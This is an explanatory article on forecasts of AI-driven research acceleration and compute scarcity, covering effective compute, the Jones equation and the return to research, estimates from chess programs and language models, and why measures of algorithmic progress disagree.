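# Forecasts of the pace of AI-driven innovation and the role of compute scarcity

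## What is forecast, and in what units

Forecasts of AI-driven innovation estimate how quickly AI will improve once AI systems do much of the research that improves them, and how much this will speed up progress in other technology. Economists and AI researchers have debated these questions for decades, mostly in theory. The questions became practical when developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic began using their own systems for a large share of the programming and experimental work on their next models.

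The disputed claim is that several years of AI progress could happen in one. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, describes a strong version in its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, writing that some economic models predict "many years of progress at the current rate being compressed into months". Sceptics expect one of several obstacles to prevent this, above all a shortage of computing power, or compute, which researchers measure in operations performed or chips available.

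### Years of progress per year

A phrase like "two years of progress in one year" describes how fast a measure of AI capability is growing now, divided by how fast it grew in some reference period. If an index gained 15 points a year in the reference period and gains 30 points a year today, developers are making two years of progress per year. The index's unit cancels out.

Estimates of a speedup depend on the reference period, and forecasters choose different ones. METR's staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. They estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or roughly two years of progress in one, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in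 October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's headline comparison is with March 2024 to October 2025, according to passages from the assessment that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic had earlier written a similar-sounding threshold into its own safety policy. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on that policy, reproduces the wording. The threshold was met if the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it would in two years at the average rate between early 2018 and early 2024. Both organisations describe two years of progress in one, but they use different baseline years and measures, so a developer could meet one threshold without meeting the other.

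Many forecasts give a date instead of a rate, and the date depends on the milestone. Some forecasters predict when AI will take over AI research, others when it will do all white-collar work or when people will lose the ability to change course. thezvi lists these and other milestones, and complains that people who argue about "timelines" often have different ones in mind.

### Effective compute

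Progress in AI has three main inputs. Developers can use more training compute, meaning running more chips for longer to produce the model they release. They can also find better algorithms, or collect more and better data for the model to learn from.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If reproducing last year's model takes a third of the compute today, efficiency has tripled. Their example is GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

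Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with 4 times the chips and 3 times the efficiency has 12 times the effective compute, and should get about the same model as one using the old methods on 12 times the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that efficiency in the main phase of training has roughly tripled each year.

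Because the two factors multiply, two years of progress in one year means squaring the yearly growth, and three years means cubing it. If a normal year brings a 12-fold gain, the demands on algorithms look like this:

| Years of progress made in one year | Growth in effective compute | Efficiency gain needed if training compute still grows fourfold | Efficiency gain needed if training compute stays flat |
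|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold |
| 2 | 144-fold | 36-fold | 144-fold |
| 3 | 1,728-fold | 432-fold | 1,728-fold |

A 36-fold gain contains about 3.3 times as many doublings as a 3-fold gain. So to double the overall pace while the supply of training chips grows as usual, researchers would have to improve algorithms more than three times as fast as before. If the chip supply stopped growing, they would have to improve algorithms 2.3 times as fast just to maintain the old overall pace. A forecast of extremely fast progress therefore has to be largely a forecast about algorithms.

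The formula does not include data. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of good data among the things that could hold capabilities back, though they also cite Ho and colleagues, who think most algorithmic improvements let a developer get more out of the same data. The formula also treats a better algorithm as equally useful at every scale of training, which other researchers dispute.

### Three uses of the same chips

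Effective compute covers only the chips that train the released model. Developers also need chips to try out research ideas (experiment compute) and to run finished models, either for customers or as automated researchers (inference compute). Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and nearly all the rest for experiments.

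Compute scarcity limits progress at different steps, depending on whether the compute is for training, experiments or inference. When training compute is scarce, researchers may have a better recipe but be unable to use it at full scale, so the algorithmic gain produces a smaller gain in capability. A shortage of experiment compute limits an earlier step, because human or AI researchers produce ideas faster than they can test them. Extra intelligence then helps only to the extent that it lets them choose better experiments or run fewer. When inference compute is scarce, a company may have an excellent automated researcher but be able to run only a few copies of it, or have to limit how long each copy thinks.

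Experiments, automated researchers and customers all draw on the same stock of chips. A company that moves chips from experiments to automated researchers gets more ideas but runs fewer tests. Serving customers also uses chips, though their payments help finance the next purchase. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The increase is hard to interpret without a starting level, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any developer spends on inference for research.

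### The two measures that forecasts lean on

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. It uses a statistical method from exam scoring that estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty together, based on which models do well on which tests. This puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. A common scale is useful because new models master each benchmark within a few years, and scores on the harder replacement can't be compared directly with the old ones.

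Points on the index can be roughly converted into compute. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate from Epoch's work that amounts to about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute. If better algorithms count the same as more chips, a year with a 12-fold gain in effective compute should add about 16 points.

Epoch AI, which produces the index, has tested whether the trend since 2023 is a straight line. It found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures, including the ECI. The best fit used two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted nearly as well on any single measure, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

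The ECI is limited by the benchmarks it combines, which mostly pose clearly specified problems with checkable answers. METR confined its finding about Anthropic to "well-specified tasks". A public index also covers only the models that outsiders can test. Anthropic trained several stronger models in 2026 for internal use, and METR could include them only because the company gave it access to an in-house version of the index.

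METR's time horizon measures AI models in units of human working time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the original 2025 method. METR's researchers pooled three sets of tasks, ranging from software snippets that take a person 1 to 30 seconds to research problems that take an expert a full working day. They rated each task's difficulty by how long a skilled human needs to complete it, then gave the same tasks to the models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts.

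Time horizons grow by doubling, so forecasters track the doubling time rather than the hours. Measured in hours, even a steady trend looks like a sudden acceleration. GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) had one of about 12 hours. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. At that pace, horizons double about 3 times a year instead of 1.7, so each year brings about 1.75 years of progress at the older rate.

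METR's time-horizon estimates are least precise for the newest models, which matter most for deciding whether the trend has steepened. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving little evidence of where its ability ends. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours.

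Gary Marcus raised an older objection to the design itself in *The latest AI scaling graph*. He praised the care that went into the tasks but called the premise flawed, because METR uses human time as a stand-in for difficulty and sets the bar at 50% success. One task, a payment-processing program with a 3,000-word specification, took human experts almost 24 hours on average, but it isn't necessarily harder for a machine than everything a person does in an hour. The 50% bar matters less when forecasting pace. According to Anthropic, the trend looks the same at 80% success, so a lower bar raises every model's horizon without making the line steeper.

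Lee's other criticism seems to me the more serious one for forecasting, and it applies to the ECI as well.

 

Real work depends on other people's work, its goals shift along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Neither measure includes much of this, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Much of the work on algorithms is easy to check, because one can measure whether the new code runs faster. Benchmarks may therefore measure progress on narrow capabilities fairly well but progress on broad ones poorly.

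### Feedback, automation, acceleration, explosion

The idea that AI could speed up its own development goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one better than any person at intellectual work, would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

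Cunningham and colleagues think the last step may fail, and they separate four ideas that the argument runs together.

Feedback means only that a system's output later becomes an input. Engineers have long used computers to design computers, and Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Almost nobody disputes that such feedback exists.

Full automation of AI research is a much stricter standard. AI systems would have to match or exceed the technical improvements human researchers make, at the same cost and without human help. Companies might still employ people after that point because of regulation or slow adoption.

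Acceleration in AI progress is self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster even after a developer froze its staff and its stock of chips. When better algorithms alone drive this acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion.

In the strict mathematical sense, an intelligence explosion means that capability goes to infinity in finite time. No physical system does that, and most people who use the phrase mean a very fast and very large rise in capability. A self-sustaining acceleration can fall well short of such a rise. For example, progress could speed up for a year or two and then hit a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits progress no matter how much the other inputs grow.

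Any of these can happen without the next. Even with fully automated research, progress could slow down if each new idea were enough harder to find than the last. Progress can also accelerate before automation is complete. METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report because its argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up while people still did part of the work.

The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) has been used for all of this. METR staff note that Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy use it for any feedback at all, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* applied the term to AI that helps to speed up AI research. A month later, Anthropic reserved it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and added that "we are not there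 yet". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems.

The two companies may not have disagreed about the facts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation and does not cover how fast progress would be afterwards.

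## When automated research speeds itself up and when it fades

Better algorithms let an AI developer get more research out of the same chips, but finding them uses up the easier ideas, so the next improvement usually takes more effort. Progress speeds itself up only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

To model whether automated research speeds itself up or fades, economists can use an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, long before anyone applied it to AI. Jones used it to describe productivity growth in whole economies, and others have since used it for computing hardware, farming and medicine.

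### The Jones equation

Applied to AI, the equation is:

new ideas = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and "new ideas" means the increase in A over a year. (The full equation also has a constant that sets the units, which doesn't matter here.) The exponents λ and β describe different features of research.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research effort adds up when many people work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the yearly output of ideas. Researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work or wait for each other's results, which puts λ below 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort yields only 41% more ideas. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for measuring these exponents, cites a pooled analysis of earlier studies that found this crowding effect to be fairly strong.

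The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as A grows. At β = 0 they don't get harder, and a team of constant size improves A by the same percentage every year. At β = 1 the same team adds the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage gain halves every time A doubles. If β were negative, each discovery would make the next one so much easier that a constant team's percentage gain would rise every year, even without help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, don't find a negative β. Keeping growth steady in those industries has taken more and more research.

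If ideas do get harder to find, effort has to keep growing for A to keep growing at a constant rate. Suppose effort rises by a fixed percentage each year. A's growth rate then settles at the point where the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty, which happens when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives the return to research:

r = λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

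If r is 0.5, two doublings of effort produce one doubling of efficiency.

### When AI supplies the effort

An improved AI system can do research itself, so R may rise along with A. In most industries, better products do not enlarge the research staff. A better variety of wheat, for example, does not produce more plant breeders.

The simplest version of the model assumes that a developer has automated all its research, holds its stock of chips fixed, and gets research effort in exact proportion to algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, so does R. This is a strong assumption, because A measures how cheaply a developer can train a model, and research effort depends on how many copies it can run and how good they are. But it makes the logic easy to follow. Putting A in place of R gives:

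new ideas = A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β (r above 1), the growth rate rises with A and progress accelerates. If they are equal (r = 1), A grows at a constant percentage rate. If λ is smaller (r below 1), growth slows, although A never stops rising.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. With β = 1, this factor is 2^(1−r). The table covers ten doublings of A, a 1,024-fold gain, with β = 1 and a first doubling of 3 months.

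| Return to research (r) | Each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 6.9 months | 19.5 months | 91 months |
| 1 | the same time | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 1.7 months | 0.9 months | 17 months |

Small differences in r compound, so raising it from 0.7 to 1.2 shortens the time needed for the same progress from seven and a half years to less than a year and a half. At r = 1.2, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 23 months. This is an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense, and it is also a sign that the equation must stop holding at some point.

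Even if the speedup fades, as it does at r = 0.7, a developer could make about three years of algorithmic progress in two. Efficiency has historically tripled each year, which means doubling about every 7.6 months. A first doubling of 3 months therefore assumes that automation initially makes algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. At r = 0.7, the first five doublings take about 24 months, compared with 38 months at the old pace. Progress becomes slower than before automation only with the sixth doubling.

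The feedback matters below r = 1 for another reason. If human researchers did all the work and their number never changed, each doubling at β = 1 would take twice as long as the last. With the same 3 months for the first doubling, ten doublings would take about 256 years. Historically, developers avoided this slowdown because they kept adding staff and chips.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but β also affects how quickly it does. With r still at 1.2, ten doublings take about 22 months if β is 0.5 and about 12 months if β is 2. Two forecasters who agree on r but not on β can therefore differ by nearly a factor of two on how long those doublings take.

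### The premise missing from Good's argument

The r = 0.7 row of the table meets every condition in I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Each generation of AI designs a better successor, and the process never ends. But each round takes 23% longer than the last. Good's conclusion follows only if r also exceeds 1, so that research effort grows faster than ideas become harder to find.

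Good might have replied that this treats a better machine as merely more machines, when a sufficiently intelligent system might find ideas that no number of weaker ones would reach. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) note that most models of an intelligence explosion describe AI systems becoming more numerous, whereas most people who talk about one imagine them becoming smarter. An unlimited supply of copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve very little. If intelligence matters more than numbers, the same algorithmic gain adds more research effort, and an explosion needs a smaller r. But intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than effective compute, in which case measuring progress in intelligence would give a lower r. Ho and Whitfill do not know which adjustment is larger, and nobody has a good measurement of either.

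### What economies and chess programs show about r

The best-known estimate of r is for the whole United States economy. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues asked whether ideas were getting harder to find. They compared the growth of research effort with the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). Erdil and colleagues report that study's central result as a β of about 3.1 if λ is 1, which makes r about 0.32. Doubling productivity would then take roughly a ninefold increase in research.

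Dividing productivity growth by growth in research effort gives a similar answer. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew 1.41% a year and research effort 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 from a more careful model that allowed for random fluctuations.

Erdil and colleagues also found a serious weakness in the data. Research effort and productivity both rose fairly smoothly over the period, with a correlation of 0.97, so it is very hard to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder ideas. The 66 years of data are about as informative for this purpose as three independent observations. They could not rule out that λ is zero, meaning that measured research effort had no influence on productivity. They conclude that anyone who believes researchers drove the growth must do so for other reasons, but that the low estimate of r still holds if researchers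 did drive it.

The figure of 0.32 cannot be applied directly to AI, because productivity in a whole economy depends on much besides research, and software may have more room for improvement. Erdil and colleagues therefore looked for software with a detailed record and chose Stockfish, an open-source chess program updated frequently since 2013. They could convert its gains in playing strength into efficiency gains because the project has measured how much stronger the program becomes when it runs faster. They measured research effort by the number of tests that contributors completed each day on the project's shared testing platform.

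Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48 from the chess data, which gives an r of about 0.83. The standard error is 0.15, so the conventional margin of error extends past 1. Unlike the productivity data, the chess data showed a statistically significant link between effort and progress. The researchers still call the evidence weak, because people may put more work into a program when it looks promising, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

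Stockfish also shows how misleading a quick estimate of r can be. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year while testing grew by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This division works only once both growth rates have settled down. Before then, it can make a field look much better than it will be in the long run. For example, if a new field has a team of constant size, its efficiency grows while its effort does not, so the division gives an infinite r. Forecasters who use this shortcut for AI have to assume that AI research is already on its steady path.

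### Estimates for software and AI

For four other areas of software, Erdil and colleagues knew only the average rate of improvement over a period and the number of researchers publishing in the field. They started with a wide range of possible values for r (a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5) and narrowed it using that single observation.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled about every | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
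|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all be true) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

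All four medians are above 1, which suggests a software intelligence explosion is possible, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies wholly above 1, and that estimate uses an especially rough input. Erdil and colleagues inferred its two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a remark in the summary of a paper on SAT solvers that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. They warn that they have too little data to check whether the Jones equation fits these fields at all, and that the results mean little if it doesn't.

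Even if r for SAT solvers is 3.5, progress on them did not explode, because better SAT solvers did not produce more researchers to work on them. A high return to research makes progress accelerate only when the improvements supply more research effort.

Ho and Whitfill extended the exercise to language models. Using published papers as a proxy for research effort, they found a central estimate above 1, higher than their estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning. The uncertainty was again very large, and they describe the estimates across the fields as ranging from below 1 to above 1.

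Because many people who improve language models publish little, Ho and Whitfill also estimated research effort from OpenAI's compute spending and headcount after November 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and headcount about 2.3-fold. They gave compute about two thirds of the weight, to reflect its share of research costs, so total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year in the same period, which gives an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold of 1. These figures describe a company whose compute was growing quickly. If compute for experiments stays fixed, Ho and Whitfill cut all their estimates of r to about a third of their original values, which puts every one below 1.

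Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known case for taking a software intelligence explosion seriously, in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. Their argument depends on AI taking over the research, so that each improvement also adds research effort. An explosion then requires r above 1, which they considered possible, though the evidence was imperfect and varied between fields. They did not claim that algorithms speed up their own discovery when the human research staff stays constant, and Cunningham and colleagues cite their report, along with the survey by Erdil and colleagues, as evidence that history does not support that claim. Their case is stronger than Good's because it includes the premise he left out, but it still depends on the uncertain value of r.

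### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Most of the uncertainty comes from deciding what to count as research effort. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a neural network. Today's language models depend on them, but the inspiration came largely from computer vision research. A count of language papers leaves that research out, and a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out what the company learned from universities. Effort at universities has probably grown more slowly than at the companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and thus raise r.

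Erdil and colleagues describe the same problem from the opposite side. In a young field, the number of people working directly on it grows quickly because it starts so small, while the wider community grows slowly. Counting only the direct researchers therefore gives a lower r than counting the wider community. Bloom and his co-authors ran into this too when they wanted to study the falling price of light. It depended on research into power generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to combine that effort into a single measure.

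The growth rate of efficiency is also uncertain. Besides the threefold yearly gain for the main phase of training, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Using the tenfold figure in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, and changing nothing else, would raise r from 0.96 to 2. This is only an illustration, because the two figures cover different stages of development and different years, and research effort may also have grown at a different rate. But it shows that the choice of published estimate can determine whether r is above or below the threshold. Ho and Whitfill add that researchers have only an average rate of progress for language models. Their calculations assume that progress was steady, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

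Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the Jones equation applies to a software intelligence explosion. Jones designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, research effort might grow by several orders of magnitude within a few years, and nobody has observed whether the equation holds in that range. The equation also sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. With enough automated researchers, it predicts an arbitrarily large amount of progress in five minutes, but real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Phil Trammell, an economist and one of Cunningham's co-authors, has proposed a version in which the current level of A limits how much progress extra effort can produce at any moment. This version is more realistic but harder to estimate.

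These objections count most against forecasts of extreme speed. If r is above 1, progress would tend to accelerate over the long run, but its speed in the first few months would depend on how long experiments take and how much work must happen in sequence.

### The three-factor condition

The simple model assumed that research effort rises in exact proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with a chain of separate steps. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms.

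They describe the strength of each step with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. Two effects connect today's algorithms to tomorrow's:

- A 1% rise in A changes the yearly output of ideas by (1−β)%, with effort held constant. This is the direct effect of ideas becoming harder or easier to find.
- The same 1% rise also increases capability, and through it research effort, which produces more ideas. The strength of this chain is the product of its elasticities, written below as λ × b × c. Here b is the response of research effort to capability, and c is the response of capability to efficiency.

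Progress accelerates if a 1% rise in A increases the yearly output of ideas by more than 1%, because new ideas then grow faster than the stock they add to. This requires (1−β) + λ × b × c to exceed 1. Moving β to the other side and dividing by it gives:

(λ/β) × b × c > 1

The first factor is r, the return to research. The condition is therefore that r, times the response of research effort to capability, times the response of capability to efficiency, exceeds 1. (The division assumes that β is positive, as the evidence suggests.) In the simple model, b × c is exactly 1, so the condition becomes r > 1. If a doubling of efficiency brought less than a doubling of research effort, r would have to be higher. With b × c at 0.5, for instance, it would have to exceed 2.

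The studies of chess programs, vision and language models try to measure the **return to research**. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the growth of research effort by adding up the growth of human staff, experiment compute and inference compute, weighting each by its share of research spending. This weighting is based on the assumption that a company moves money towards whichever input brings the most progress per dollar until no such move would help. At that point, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. If the company misjudges an input's value, its spending still shows what it believes the input is worth.

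**The response of research effort to capability** is the hardest factor to measure. Uplift studies compare researchers who use AI with researchers who don't, but the condition depends on how much the next improvement in AI would add. If a model had already doubled everyone's output but its successor added almost nothing, uplift would be high and this factor close to zero.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating the factor from spending instead. Suppose a 1% gain in capability is worth as much to a developer as running 2% more copies of the model, and the developer spends 10% of its research budget on running automated researchers. A 1% gain in capability then raises research effort by about 0.2%. Because the two numbers are multiplied, even a brilliant automated researcher adds little to total effort if it does only a small part of the work, and the factor should grow as developers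 hand over more. However, the budget share is not public, and researchers have only dated estimates of how many extra copies a gain in capability is worth.

**How much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency** is easier to estimate, because studies have tracked how capability rises with training compute. Their results apply directly to efficiency if better algorithms and more chips are interchangeable, but that assumption, which underlies the concept of effective compute, is disputed.

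The result does not depend on the unit used to measure capability. A scale that makes capability look twice as responsive to efficiency also makes research effort look half as responsive to capability, so the product stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues can therefore use the Epoch Capabilities Index without claiming that it measures intelligence. They estimate roughly that the product of the three factors was still below 1 in 2026, though rising.

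The condition covers only the feedback loop through better algorithms. Revenue that pays for more chips and data adds further loops, so AI progress as a whole could accelerate even if the algorithm loop alone were too weak to sustain acceleration.

### How the condition can hold and then lapse

Each of the three factors can change. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of building a model more than others, and that progress will therefore come in "growth spurts".

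Suppose training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient cuts total compute to 55%, a 1.8-fold overall gain. Making it 100 times as efficient yields only a 1.98-fold gain, and no further improvement to that process can bring the total gain above twofold. At the start, a 1% improvement in the process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. After the first tenfold gain, the same improvement raises it by only about 0.09%. The feedback loop may be strong enough to accelerate research at first, but it weakens with each improvement until AI learns to improve the other process too.

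Some algorithms also have a limit on how much they can improve. Cunningham and colleagues mention kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of what the chip can do, no researcher, human or automated, can improve it more than twofold. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much more room to improve. So it is hard to predict how long an early burst of gains from AI research will last without knowing which algorithms the gains came from.

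Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where checking whether a change worked takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster or getting better answers out of it. They expect smaller gains in designing new model architectures, where checking an idea takes far more. If they are right, the first signs of automated research will tend to overstate its long-run effect. As informal support, they cite widespread observations that AI systems working alone on optimising algorithms soon reach diminishing returns.

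A similar limit applies to work that AI cannot do. If automated researchers write code and run experiments but people still have to decide which directions are worth pursuing, extra capability shortens only the automated part. Human judgement then becomes the bottleneck, and further gains in capability add less and less to research effort, eventually almost nothing. If AI's own judgement improved, this could reverse, so the condition for self-acceleration might lapse and later return.

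Data could have a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite the argument that most apparent algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers can't keep gaining indefinitely from filtering out bad text. Designing new tasks for models to practise on may be easier to keep up, especially if AI can design them. Ho and Whitfill want experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary the data, or the reverse, because the published record does not separate the two. If most of the gains come from better data, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

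Finally, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without AI capability doing the same. If models approached a capability ceiling, developers would keep reducing the compute needed to train them, but each doubling of efficiency would add less capability. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this is happening, because each doubling of training compute has added roughly the same number of points on the capabilities index across many orders of magnitude.

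## How fast algorithms improve, and how much that depends on scale

Estimating the return to research requires a figure for how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Published figures range from about 1.5-fold to 20-fold a year, partly because nobody can observe efficiency directly. Researchers instead take a gain in capability, subtract the part that extra training compute explains, and attribute the remainder to better algorithms.

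### Why errors in compute estimates matter so much

Suppose the best model gains 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in a year, equivalent to roughly a 12-fold increase in effective compute. If its developer used 4 times as much training compute as the year before, better algorithms account for the remaining factor of 3. If it used 6 times as much, algorithms account for a factor of 2, and if it used twice as much, a factor of 6. Overestimating the growth in training compute therefore underestimates algorithmic progress by the same factor, and vice versa.

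Such errors are likely because developers have published little about training compute since 2024. They distort estimated rates of progress most over short periods. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating this as a trend would imply a fivefold gain every month, or 5^12 (about 240 million-fold) a year.

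Ho describes two ways to estimate how fast algorithms improve. One is to pick a capability level and track how much compute models needed to reach it over time. Few models sit at any given level, so a single outlier can change the result substantially. The other is to fit a statistical model of capability, compute and release date to many AI models at once. This uses more data but requires stronger assumptions. In the best-known example, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption can bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

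Distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, adds a further distortion. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so this looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, even though the large model had to be trained first.

### Estimates from 3-fold to 20-fold a year

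Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied pretraining, the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates try to include post-training, in which developers refine the model with human feedback and practice tasks. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker made one in 2025, Aaron Scher made a much higher one the same year, and Ho gave his best guess in 2026.

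| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval, later data) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Whole process, but mostly pretraining data | 3- to 3.5-fold, depending on who reports it | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho | All training compute, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |
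| Scher | Mostly pretraining | 16-fold median, 20-fold best guess | 2 to 200 (80%) |

Estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. Post-training made a large difference from late 2024, when the first reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as ordinary models would have with about ten times the pretraining compute. There is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend from that jump.

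Scher tracked one capability level over time. This method measures how efficiently developers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. Followers know that the level is reachable, and they can sometimes learn from the leader's outputs (distillation). The leader may therefore be improving more slowly than followers catch up, and forecasts of self-accelerating research are about the leader. But distillation can't be the whole explanation for fast catch-up, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very high rates.

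Ho gets a lower estimate, a 2- to 5-fold gain a year, by comparing two models trained with about the same amount of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test. He is also uneasy about his own tenfold estimate. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar.

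### Rebuilding the gains in the laboratory

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments rather than the historical record to try to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain.

They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones, one at a time. For each version they measured the compute needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. The largest reduction in compute, 1.87-fold, came from a change in where the network rescales its internal signals. A better way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold reduction, and different schedules for adjusting the learning rate made almost no difference.

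The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the gains from four changes made since 2017 should have given a 3.55-fold improvement, but the combined changes produced only a 1.33-fold improvement. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so anyone judging by that test would overrate the modern engine.

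The total gain at this small scale was only 7.9-fold, even including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Adding generous published estimates for better data and other techniques raised it to about 76-fold, still almost 300 times smaller than the historical estimate.

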